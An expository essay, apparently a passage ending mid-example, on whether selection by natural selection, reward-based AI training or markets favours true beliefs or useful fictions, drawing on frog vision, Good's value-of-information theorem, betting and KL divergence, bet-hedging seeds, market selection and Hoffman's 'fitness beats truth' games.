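# Does selection for achieving goals produce true beliefs or useful fictions?

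## What selection rewards, and four kinds of useful fiction

Natural selection, the training of AI systems by reward, and market competition are all forms of selection. Each keeps or strengthens agents, or parts of agents, according to how well their behaviour scores. A belief affects the score only through what the agent does. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this kind of selection favours true beliefs. Some argue that an agent that reliably gets what it needs must have a mostly accurate picture of its surroundings, since acting on a wrong picture tends to end badly. Others argue that success requires only a picture that leads to the right acts, and that a useful fiction will often work as well as an accurate one, or better. A useful fiction is a belief or representation that helps its holder succeed even though it is false, biased or misleadingly incomplete.

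Frogs are the standard example. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog leaps at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one, but will starve among food that lies still. They recorded from single optic nerve fibres while moving objects in front of the frog's eye, and found four groups of fibres, which respond to sustained contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. The fibres for convex shapes hardly respond when a dotted pattern moves as a whole, but if one dot moves relative to the rest, they respond to it as if it were alone. Much of the sorting of prey from background therefore happens in the eye.

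In a pond, snapping at small dark moving things works because they are usually edible. But the frog will also snap at and swallow a BB, the little metal ball that an air gun fires. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog has then believed something false. It has if its inner state stands for "food", but not if that state stands for "small dark moving thing".

### How beliefs come under selection

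*The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2010) defines a belief as a functional state of an organism that endorses some state of affairs as actual. A belief guides action only together with a goal. For example, the belief that there is food in the fridge sends a person to the kitchen only if they are hungry. Selection therefore acts on combinations of beliefs and goals, and a false belief can do as well as a true one if it happens to be paired with a goal that makes the resulting action equally useful. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this possibility to argue against combining evolution with naturalism.

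Beliefs are one kind of representation, an internal state that is about something and can be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. The possibility of error separates a representation from a mere effect. For example, spots that look like measles but have another cause do not misrepresent anything.

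Many beliefs come in degrees. An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world after taking in the evidence. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* describes a pond where a fly is present on 1/8 of occasions, a BB on 5/8, and neither on 2/8. A frog that sees a dark speck but cannot tell whether it is a fly or a BB should put the probability of a fly at 1/8 divided by 6/8, which is 1/6.

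How the frog should act on that probability depends on the payoff function, which assigns each state of the world, or each act in it, a benefit to the agent. Payoffs vary with the agent as well as the world. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, point out that eucalyptus leaves are food for a hungry koala, useless to a sated koala looking for a mate, and poisonous to a hungry human. In Roche and Sober's pond, a fly has a payoff of 2 and a swallowed BB has a payoff of −80. The expected payoff of snapping at a speck is therefore (1/6 × 2) − (5/6 × 80), or about −66, so the frog does better not to snap.

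A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and its current goal. The real frog's policy is roughly to snap at anything small, dark and moving. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, changes a policy by trial and error. A program acts, a rule scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The score measures the program's performance, not whether anything inside it amounts to a belief about the world, let alone a true one.

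### Three standards of accuracy

People who ask whether selection produces accurate beliefs use "accurate" in at least three ways, and an agent's beliefs can be accurate in one sense but not in another.

One standard is discrimination, the ability to tell different states of the world apart. Roche and Sober show that it can pull against avoiding error. They compare two frogs. The safe frog has two beliefs available to it, "fly or BB" and "neither", and is never wrong. The risky frog has three, "fly", "BB" and "neither", and sometimes confuses flies with BBs. Because the safe frog treats both objects alike, it eats every BB it meets. The risky frog does better whenever

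c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

where c is the cost of eating a BB and b the benefit of eating a fly, s₂ and s₁ are the frequencies of BBs and flies, e₂ is the chance of taking a BB for a fly, and e₁ the chance of taking a fly for a BB. The left side is what the risky frog saves by leaving BBs alone, and the right side is what it loses by leaving flies alone. With the payoffs above and an error rate of four in ten in both directions, it saves 30 per occasion and loses 0.1. A frog with many false beliefs beats a frog with none. The inequality holds until the error rate reaches 200 in 201, though by then it is hard to see why anyone would still describe the frog's states as beliefs about flies and BBs, and Roche and Sober allow that the risky strategy may require error rates below one half.

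Another standard is whether a perception preserves the structure of what is perceived, such as the order from less to more. In the study of perception, one that does is called "veridical". Prakash and colleagues use the example of loudness. The perceived loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone grows as the amplitude of the sound raised to the power 0.67, so doubling the amplitude makes the tone seem only about 1.6 times as loud, but a tone with greater amplitude still seems louder. A sense for oxygen might not preserve order. People need air with between 19.5 and 23.5 per cent oxygen, and a sense that produced one feeling inside that range and a different one both above and below it would be an excellent guide to danger, but people could not use it to tell whether there was too much oxygen or too little.

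The remaining standard is correct probabilities. A posterior is correct when it matches what the evidence supports, given how often things really happen. A common test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the agent is right. The frog that gives every speck a one-in-six chance of being a fly is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell a fly from a BB.

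People in this dispute often switch between standards of accuracy without saying so. Prakash and colleagues conclude that selection almost surely makes perception non-veridical, by which they mean that payoffs rarely preserve structures such as order. A related theorem is summarized as "fitness beats truth". Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, reply that partly accurate perceivers win once the environment changes. But they measure accuracy by comparing probabilities, such as how often a red and a green patch lie side by side in the world and how often the perceiver sees them side by side. Each group could be right by its own measure. The philosophers who began the argument were mostly using a third standard, the share of an organism's beliefs that is true.

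### Four kinds of useful fiction

The mildest kind of useful fiction leaves things out. A frog among motionless worms doesn't treat them as food, but it need not believe anything false about them. This omission leaves it hungry only where food doesn't move. Every finite believer leaves things out (McKay and Dennett observe that no brain could hold a separate belief about each prime number), so an omission should count as a fiction only when it misleads.

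Biased estimates tend to err in one direction. McKay and Dennett's example is the car mirror that makes vehicles look farther away than they are. The mirror gives the driver a wider field of view and carries a printed warning about the distortion. They caution that the distortion itself doesn't help the driver and is only a side effect of the wider view. The same caution applies to many supposed cases of useful bias in biology.

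A shortcut is a rule that earns reward in training because of a coincidence and fails when the coincidence ends. Some ocean bacteria that cannot live with oxygen carry tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Moving towards magnetic north had kept them safe in their habitat, so they had never needed to distinguish that direction from safety.

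In self-deception, a person has evidence that would support a more accurate belief but handles it in a biased way and ends up with a false or inflated one, as when a mediocre driver remembers compliments and forgets scrapes. It is the most disputed of the four. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection favoured in their own right, not as side effects, and accepted only one candidate, the "positive illusions" people have about themselves. Millikan (2010) questioned whether even these qualify. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also found the case for positive illusions weak, although they think adaptive belief systems depend heavily on other kinds of false belief.

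The distinction matters in practice because different remedies work on different fictions. A wider range of tests will expose a shortcut, but more evidence may do little for a self-deceiver, who already had enough.

### The first arguments among philosophers

In July 1881, Darwin wrote to William Graham of a "horrid doubt" whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals. The American philosopher W. V. Quine found evolution reassuring because, as he wrote in 1969, creatures that persistently draw wrong inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" (quoted in the blog Semiautomatic Waffle, 2022).

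Quine's claim is narrower than people often assume. In another passage, reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he credited natural selection with our sense of which things are similar, to the extent that this sense gives "reasonable success in our primitive inductions". He then described science as moving away from this animal sense of similarity towards something more objective. So for Quine, selection explains why people can predict what bread and tigers will do, but it does not show that their innate way of sorting things matches how the world is actually divided.

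Jerry Fodor went further, arguing that nothing in the evolutionary or scientific worldview even suggests that cognition has any proper function other than "the fixation of true beliefs" (quoted in Prakash and colleagues). Ruth Millikan defined an organ's proper function as whatever earlier organs of that type did that explains why the type survived. She held that all our belief-producing mechanisms share at least one function, "helping to produce true beliefs" (quoted in Angelucci and colleagues).

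Something can have a function of this kind without performing it often. Millikan's example, which McKay and Dennett repeat, is that sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, although hardly any do. Similarly, a mechanism could have the function of producing true beliefs and be wrong most of the time. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means "frog food" because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state is false when the frog snaps at a BB. Critics object that by this reasoning the state should mean something absurdly specific, such as "uninfected food with no crow standing by", since those conditions also mattered to the ancestors. If the content of a belief comes from the conditions under which acting on it used to help, then the connection between true beliefs and success is also partly a matter of definition, and it gives less independent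 support to the idea that selection favours truth.

Churchland (1987), in *Epistemology in The Age of Neuroscience*, denied that true belief is a goal of human nervous systems. She thought their main job is to get the parts of the body where they need to be for the organism to survive. Her best-known line, reproduced on the blog The Constructive Curmudgeon (2011), is "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." In the sentences before it, she wrote more moderately that a fancier way of representing the world is an advantage so long as it suits the organism's way of life and improves its chances. This leaves room for many true representations, wherever truth helps control movement.

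Stephen Stich made the most detailed case against the optimists. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), he reconstructed their argument as follows: natural selection favours ways of inferring that generally yield true beliefs, because true beliefs help an organism cope; such ways of inferring are rational; therefore natural selection favours rational inference. He rejected both premises.

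Stich cited experiments by John Garcia and co-workers against the first. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then a dose of radiation strong enough to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage, or pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill, which was false in the laboratory because the radiation had caused the illness. Stich suspected that most illness among wild rats does not come from distinctive-tasting food either, in which case the innate strategy yields mostly false beliefs, though he admitted he knew of no data on this. His argument requires only that selection could favour a strategy that is usually wrong, provided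 it is right when it matters most.

That possibility is real, but the rats are weak evidence that selection has made use of it. A rat that correctly put the chance of poison at one in ten might still refuse the food, because missing a meal does little harm and poison may kill. Garcia's experiments measured avoidance, so they cannot distinguish this cautious rat from one with a false belief. Stich anticipated the objection that an aversion is not a belief, and replied that selection could produce error-prone inference just as easily as error-prone aversions. He may be right, but McKay and Dennett require that a genuine case of adaptive false belief not reduce to a cautious way of acting, and that requirement is hard to meet.

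Stich's objection to the second premise has held up better. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but keeps swallowing BBs rolled past it until it is too full to leap. The toad's way of inferring what is edible is generally right where toads live. Stich was inclined to think it inappropriate for BBs, though he sympathised with readers who could not say what counts as rational for a toad. He was surer about people, who apply rules of thumb that worked in other settings to problems none of their ancestors faced, such as finding the causes of cancer.

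### Natural selection, gradient training and markets

These arguments concerned natural selection, but other processes share its defining feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske all allowed other processes, such as learning, to confer functions, and that some philosophers think any process that retains some variants over others can do so, even if nothing reproduces. Gradient training, the usual way of training an artificial neural network, fits that looser description. An algorithm estimates how a small change to each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) would alter the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it.

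The three selectors work at very different speeds. Angelucci and colleagues expect that a visual system tuned purely to payoffs would need generations to readjust after those payoffs changed. A training run can make many thousands of adjustments in a day. The speed of market selection varies, since one bad week can ruin a trader but a lucky trader may go on for years.

They also differ in how varied their tests are. An animal feeds, flees and finds mates with the same pair of eyes, so a fault that is harmless in one task may be harmful in another. But all these tests take place in the habitats where its ancestors lived. A training run contains whatever its designers include, from a single game to an enormous mixture of tasks. A market applies one test, profit, to whatever events people choose to trade on.

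The difference that affects belief most directly is what passes from one round of selection to the next. Genes carry the machinery for forming beliefs but very few particular beliefs, so every young frog starts with much the same eye and no memory of the BBs that other frogs encountered. In gradient training, the parameters carry over, along with any facts or falsehoods they encode. In markets, capital carries over, along with methods that other traders imitate, and a trader who was right for bad reasons has as much to bet the next day as one who was right for good reasons.

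## Why accurate probabilities pay

The best general arguments that success requires truth are about probabilities and average results over many occasions. A trader can be right by luck for a while, but luck averages out. An agent that has to act under uncertainty does best, on average, when the probabilities behind its choices are correct. Where gains and losses compound, as they do with capital and populations, a modest error in those probabilities can be ruinous.

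### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected payoff by looking at free evidence before it acts, as long as it uses the evidence well. Ramsey had proved the same thing earlier, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces another early version to a 1931 article.

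Okasha (2013), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, has a convenient example. An animal is foraging where there may be a snake or a leopard. It can stay put, climb a tree or flee, with these payoffs in offspring:

| | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.83 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.67 |

If the animal knows only these frequencies, it should stay put. Suppose it also receives a signal, "safe" or "unsafe", that always correctly indicates whether a predator is near but not which kind. After "unsafe", the chance of a snake is 2/3 and the chance of a leopard is 1/3, so climbing averages 8/3 offspring, fleeing 4/3 and staying put 0. An animal that stays put after "safe" and climbs after "unsafe" averages (1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × 8/3), or about 6.33 offspring, compared with 5 if it always stays put.

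The proof is short. Call the best act without evidence a₀. Whatever signal e arrives, a₀ is still available, so the best act given e must be worth at least as much, given e, as a₀ is. Averaging over the signals, each weighted by its probability p(e), gives

Σ p(e) × max E[V(a) | e] ≥ Σ p(e) × E[V(a₀) | e] = E[V(a₀)]

where V(a) is the payoff of act a, E[ ] is an expected value, and the maximum is over all acts. The left side is what the agent expects if it looks first, and the right side is what it expects if it doesn't. Looking is strictly better whenever some possible signal would make a different act better than a₀.

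Good compared using the evidence with ignoring it, while Okasha compared every possible way of using it. For example, a very cautious animal might flee whenever the signal is "unsafe", because fleeing never yields less than 1. It would average 5.67. By a similar argument, applied to each signal, Okasha proved that a policy that always picks the act with the highest expected payoff, given the correct posterior, does strictly better than any policy that doesn't. If selection maximises average offspring, it should therefore produce animals that behave as if they had accurate probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

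An animal with the rule "if unsafe, climb" follows the optimal policy without representing any probabilities. It only behaves as if it did, and Okasha warns against confusing it with an animal that has beliefs and updates them. Even an animal with beliefs needs only a rough approximation to the truth. Climbing beats fleeing whenever the chance that the predator is a snake exceeds 0.4. The true chance is 0.67, but an animal that put it at 0.45 or 0.99 would also climb, and would leave as many offspring.

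A single decision therefore tests only whether a belief is on the right side of a threshold. An agent that faces many decisions with different thresholds has less room for error, and in the limit every inaccuracy lowers its expected payoff. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the graph of the best act's expected payoff against the agent's posterior is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and that every convex graph belongs to some decision problem. The animal's graph consists of straight segments, and an error that stays within a segment doesn't reduce the expected payoff. If the graph curves everywhere, every error reduces it, which is how scoring rules for forecasters work.

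Good's guarantee has conditions. He calculates expected payoffs from the agent's own probabilities, so an animal that had the signals the wrong way round would expect to gain from them but would actually average 2.5. The agent also needs definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise ones, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that such an agent, if it judges acts by their worst case, can lose from a free signal that it cannot ignore. The agent's acts must also not change how likely the states are, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. This condition often fails in games, and knowledge can also hurt a player when opponents can see that the player has it.

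### What a false probability costs when gains compound

In a hypothetical game, two gamblers repeatedly bet on an event with two outcomes, A and B, where A has a probability of 0.6. In each round, both bet all their money, dividing it between A and B in proportion to the probabilities they assign, and the money on the winning outcome doubles. One gambler assigns A its true probability of 0.6, and the other assigns it 0.8.

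When A comes up, the accurate gambler's money is multiplied by 1.2 and the overconfident gambler's by 1.6. When B comes up, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.4. The overconfident gambler does better in six rounds out of ten, but in each of the other four keeps only half as large a share of their money as the accurate gambler does. If both start with £1,000, a typical run of 100 rounds, with 60 As and 40 Bs, leaves the accurate gambler with about £7,500, some 35,000 times the overconfident gambler's 21 pence.

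The general formula comes from taking logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. In the long run, the log of a gambler's wealth grows each round by the average log of the factors above. When we subtract one gambler's growth rate from the other's, the odds cancel, because they affect both alike. What remains is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(e) × log[p(e) / q(e)]

where p(e) is the true probability of outcome e and q(e) the probability the gambler believes. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. Here it is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105 nats a round (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Over 100 rounds that makes 10.5 nats, and e to the power 10.5 is roughly 35,000.

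This kind of betting has no safe range for false beliefs, unlike the animal's choice between climbing and fleeing, but small errors lose little money. A gambler who believed the probability was 0.61 would be only about 2 per cent behind after 100 rounds. A gambler who gives an outcome zero probability, and so bets nothing on it, goes bankrupt the first time it happens.

The accurate gambler does better in the typical case, but not on average. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the overconfident gambler's money grows by 12 per cent a round and the accurate gambler's by 4 per cent. A few extraordinary runs of As account for the higher average, and almost nobody experiences them.

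The divergence measures the cost of the bets, so it measures the cost of the belief only if the gambler bets in proportion to the probabilities he believes. Someone who was sure that A had a probability of 0.8 but staked only 60 per cent on it would do as well as the accurate gambler, because his caution would exactly offset his false belief.

### Seeds and weather

Many desert plants face this kind of bet. If all of a plant's seeds germinate in a dry year, they all die, so some stay dormant in the ground. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) models a population with two kinds of year and two ways for an organism to develop, each suited to one kind of year and fatal in the other. An organism that develops correctly leaves 7 offspring in the first kind of year and 3.5 in the second. If the first kind of year has probability p, a lineage grows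 fastest in the long run by putting exactly a fraction p of its members into the form suited to that year. The best split doesn't depend on the payoffs of 7 and 3.5. A lineage that puts any other fraction x into that form grows more slowly by D(p‖x) per generation, like the gambler.

In this model, a cue about the coming year raises the growth rate by exactly its mutual information with the weather, which is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the weather. When p is 0.6, a perfect forecast adds 0.67 nats to the growth rate, nearly doubling the factor by which the lineage grows each generation.

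The link is looser when mistakes are survivable. In another of their examples, the right form leaves 5 offspring in the first kind of year and 3 in the second, and the wrong form leaves 1 in either. Mixing the two forms is then worthwhile only if the first kind of year has a probability between 1/7 and 5/7. Outside that range every member should develop the same way, so the exact probability doesn't matter, as with the animal in the tree. When mistakes are survivable, the mutual information is only an upper limit on the cue's value, and even that limit depends on every member receiving the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama's *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (2019) shows that when each cell senses its surroundings for itself, the signal is worth more on average than its mutual information, because cells that happen to sense well multiply.

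This is strong evidence that selection can build accurate probabilities into a lineage. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the probability is reflected in the proportions of the population and no individual seed needs to represent it.

Okasha points out that the case for Bayesian behaviour assumes that risks are independent, so that one animal's encounter with a snake doesn't change the chance that another will meet one. When a risk such as weather affects the whole population at once, selection no longer maximises average offspring. In the first model with p at 0.6, a seed that maximised its own expected offspring would always choose the first form, which averages 4.2 offspring against 1.4 for the second. Yet selection favours a lineage in which four in ten seeds choose the second. An observer who ascribed beliefs to the seeds, and assumed that they were maximising expected offspring,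 would have to conclude that they were too pessimistic, putting the chance of the first kind of year at only 1/3, where the two forms have equal expected offspring. Okasha, citing work by Arthur Robson and John McNamara, says that in general, when risk is shared, the best behaviour corresponds to probabilities biased towards the states in which the whole population does badly.

The same behaviour can also be described with true probabilities. If each organism's payoff is its number of offspring relative to the population average, the two forms are exactly equal at 0.6. A true belief with one goal and a false belief with another therefore produce identical seeds, which is the problem McKay and Dennett's definition of belief raised earlier. Okasha doubts that organisms could calculate their relative success, and equally doubts that they could tell shared risks from independent ones and update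 differently for each. He concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, but that the case is "not watertight". He also notes that people are poor at calculating conditional probabilities.

### Information at a price

Animals can rarely gather evidence without giving something up. Sense organs need energy, and an animal watching for predators isn't eating. In Okasha's example, the "safe or unsafe" signal raises average offspring from 5 to 6.33, so it is worth having if obtaining it lowers the average by less than 1.33. An animal that could also tell snakes from leopards would average 6.67. But if the sharper eyes this required reduced its average by half an offspring, selection would favour the animal that could not tell them apart.

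Lumping different things together is probably the most common way that selection leaves a picture of the world incomplete. Like Roche and Sober's safe frog, an animal that lumps snakes and leopards together is never wrong, but it still does better by using the correct odds of each.

*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) extends the standard biological version of Good's theorem to cases where acquiring information reduces fitness. It also examines when information has no benefit even before that loss is counted, as when every act but one leads to no offspring, or when the observations that would call for a different act never occur. In such cases, ignorance is better if acquiring the information reduces fitness at all. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that for a population in a fluctuating environment, each additional bit of information adds less to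 fitness than the one before, although in that model the gain never falls to zero. If acquiring each bit reduces fitness by the same amount, there is a point at which the population does better to stop learning.

### Markets

Economists have long hoped that markets select among traders as natural selection does among animals. According to this idea, called the market selection hypothesis, traders with accurate beliefs take money from traders without them until prices reflect the accurate beliefs.

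The result holds in a complete market, where for every possible event traders can buy a security that pays out only if that event happens. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, illustrate it with traders who, like the gamblers above, invest in proportion to their beliefs. The price of the security for outcome A is then the average of the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and two traders with equal wealth believe it is 0.6 and 0.8. The price is 0.70. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth falls from 50 to 43 per cent. If B happens, it rises to 67 per cent. Bayes' rule would give the same numbers to someone who started out thinking the two traders' theories equally likely. Wealth moves between the traders as a Bayesian's probability would move between their theories, and the price settles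 at 0.6.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general version. In a complete market, which traders survive depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are. Their attitudes to risk don't matter, at least if the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Among equally patient traders, those who learn the truth drive out those who don't. Among Bayesians who all learn it, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate drive out the rest, because they learn faster.

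Patience can make up for error, however. In the simplest case, a trader's survival depends on the log of the discount factor (the weight the trader gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's) minus the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Suppose the trader who believes 0.8 has a discount factor of 0.95 and the accurate trader has one of 0.85. The mistaken trader reinvests enough to end up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at 0.8. The market price in this example also can't end up more accurate than the most accurate trader. If no trader has the right probability, the price settles at the belief of the trader with the best combination of accuracy and patience.

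In incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose out to equally patient traders with false beliefs. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two traders buy the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One of them knows this, and the other believes that it triples. Given their preferences, the optimist saves more and so grows richer. The accurate buyer starts with half of the pair's wealth and has less than 3 per cent of it by the tenth period. The optimist would have wasted money on a security that paid out only when the asset tripled, but no such security exists in this market. The example is contrived, as they admit, and with other preferences a trader who expected a higher return would save less. The accurate buyer ends up poorer without making a mistake, because spending more now best satisfies that buyer's preferences.

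*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that the problem extends beyond special examples. When there are fewer independent securities than possible states of the world, several different sets of probabilities lead a trader to make the same trades. Any trader who survives in such a market could therefore have survived equally well with some false beliefs. Some survivors with false beliefs also influence prices, which would change if those traders learned the truth. So markets correct beliefs that people can bet on, but may not correct others.

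### When no available model is true

In the cases so far, selection could usually favour someone who had the right probabilities. Often nobody has them, because real environments are more complicated than any model an animal or a trader could hold. The competing models are then all wrong to some degree. Massari and Newton (2026), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, ask which of them selection favours.

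Their main example is a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Bob considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 0.45 or that it is 0.9. Each round, he bets on heads or tails and earns a dollar if he is right. Bayesian learning leads him to 0.45, because that model diverges less from the truth (about 0.127 nats, against 0.154 for 0.9). He then believes tails is slightly more likely, so he bets on tails every time and earns an average of 30 cents per round. If he had settled on 0.9, the model further from the truth, he would have bet on heads and averaged 70 cents, as much as someone who knew the true chance of heads.

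Massari and Newton contrast him with Alice, who updates the same way but scores each model by the money it would have earned her. She ends up believing 0.9. Selection on a population also favors models by their payoffs. If everyone faces separate tosses, the model with the highest average payoff takes over. If everyone faces the same toss, the model with the highest average log payoff takes over, as with the seeds, provided payoffs stay above zero. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, an earlier paper by Massari and Newton (2020), describes a population of Bayesians in this position as vulnerable to invasion.

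Which of the two false models does better depends on the kind of bet. If Bob and Alice had to split their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs and let it compound, divergence would determine who did better, and Bob would typically be about 14 times richer than Alice after 100 tosses. Divergence measures a belief's practical value for someone who bets this way, but someone choosing between two acts may do better with a model that has a higher divergence and happens to lead them to the right act.

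The problem is worse when an agent's actions determine what evidence it sees. Massari and Newton discuss a monopolist, from earlier work by Yaw Nyarko, who can charge a price of 2 or 10. The monopolist would actually sell about 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, earning 68 or 20. But none of the demand curves the monopolist considers is the true one. Charging 2 leads the monopolist to accept a curve that is exactly right about sales at that price but predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for earnings of 100. The monopolist therefore raises the price, sells only 2 units, and switches to another curve, on which the low price looks better. This cycle repeats indefinitely. More data doesn't help, because the sales at each price support a curve that favors the other price.

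Adding the true probability to the list of options would solve only part of the problem. If Bob could also consider a 0.7 probability of heads, Bayesian learning would lead him to it and he would earn his 70 cents. Alice, who goes by earnings alone, would have no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.9, since she would bet on heads with either model.

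## The theorem that fitness beats truth

Alice earned as much with the wrong probability of heads as she would have with the right one. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, makes a much stronger claim about perception. In papers with Manish Singh, Chetan Prakash and others, he argues that natural selection tends to drive accurate perception to extinction, and that people have no good reason to think the world resembles what they see.

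Hoffman calls this the interface theory of perception. Prakash and colleagues explain it in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* by comparing perception to a computer desktop. The desktop hides the machine's circuitry behind simple icons, so people who know nothing about circuits can control the machine by moving the icons. According to the theory, space and time are our desktop, and physical objects are icons on it.

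Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, distinguish the interface view of perception from two older views. Naive realists hold that perception resembles all of reality. Critical realists, who include most perception researchers, hold that it resembles part of reality, or at least preserves relations such as the order from less to more. An interface strategy can sort states of the world by their payoff and ignore the states' own structure, so it need not resemble reality or preserve such relations.

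### Games with a price on information

Interface strategies have an advantage when the payoff peaks at a middle amount. A person can die from too little water or too much, and the same is true of salt and oxygen. Hoffman and his colleagues expect such payoffs to be common because organisms have to keep their internal conditions steady.

Mark and colleagues tested perceptual strategies in simulated competitions. In the basic game, two players drawn at random from an infinite population choose between three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. A Truth player sees the exact amounts. A Simple player sees a territory as green if the amount is above some threshold and as red otherwise, and takes a green one if there is one. Seeing more detail takes more time and energy, so Simple chooses first, and the game subtracts from each player's payoff for the information it uses, which is 3 bits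 for Simple and about 20 for Truth. A strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its payoffs.

In the simplest version, where the payoff is the amount of food, a player choosing at random would average 50.5 units, and one with first choice and perfect knowledge would average 75.5. The paper's formulas give about 70 for a Simple player with first choice and the best threshold, so one bit per territory provides more than three quarters of the benefit of perfect knowledge. Simple drives Truth to extinction for most thresholds and most payoff penalties for information.

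Simple is still a critical realist, since green always means more food than red. To test an interface strategy, Mark and colleagues changed the payoff to a bell curve with its peak at 50 units. They compared Truth with two players that each see three colours. The critical realist's colours stand for low, middling and high amounts. The interface player sees green near the peak, yellow for amounts that are somewhat too low or somewhat too high, and red at both extremes. When information is free, the average payoffs are:

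| | Against critical realist | Against interface | Against Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical realist | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| Interface | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Truth | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

Truth does best against every opponent. It takes over the population as long as getting information uses up less than about 4.3 per cent of its payoff. Above that, the interface player takes over. At 10 per cent, Truth loses about 6.5 units per game to getting information, and the interface player loses about 0.4. In a world with 30 resources in each territory, Truth has far more to look at, and the interface player wins once the share passes 0.5 per cent.

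Truth therefore loses these games because gathering more information lowers its payoff, just as sharper eyes leave the animal in Okasha's example with half an offspring fewer. The comparison between the two three-colour players is more informative about the interface theory, because both lose the same amount for information. The interface player does about three units better against every opponent. An animal limited to three categories does better if it bases them on payoff rather than amount.

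The advantage comes from which distinctions a player keeps. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) went through every possible way of representing a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the task is to report the first digit. A representation that merges 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, carries one bit of information and always gives the right answer. One that merges only 00 with 10 carries 1.5 bits on average, but a player using it can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Yet, as Good's theorem implies, if extra distinctions take no resources to keep, adding them to a representation never lowers the best payoff available with it.

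Mark and colleagues wrote that selection can drive truth to extinction, not that it always does, and that their results might be an artefact of the particular simulations they ran. The simulated environments never changed, for example, and the players could not learn.

### Two strategies with the same evidence

The theorem removes the penalty for acquiring information. The published paper is *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), and the details here come from a manuscript of the same title by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues. Two players look at the same territories and receive the same sensory state from each. Both know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce each sensory state, and what its payoff is. From the first two, both can calculate p(w | x), the correct posterior probability of world state w given sensory state x, but they differ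 in what they do next.

The "Truth" strategy finds the single most probable world state for each territory, looks up its payoff, and chooses the territory where this payoff is highest. The "fitness-only" strategy calculates the average payoff of each territory over all the world states it might be in,

F(x) = Σ p(w | x) × f(w)

where f(w) is the payoff of state w, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

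In the manuscript's example, an animal has to choose between two foods. There are three kinds of food, and the animal's senses have only two states, x₁ and x₂:

| Food | How common | Chance of producing x₁ | Chance of producing x₂ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| w₂ | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| w₃ | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

One of the two foods on offer produces x₁ and the other produces x₂. The overall probability of x₁ is (1/7 × 1/4) + (3/7 × 3/4) + (3/7 × 1/4), or 13/28. Bayes' rule then gives the three foods probabilities of 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13 after x₁, and 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 after x₂.

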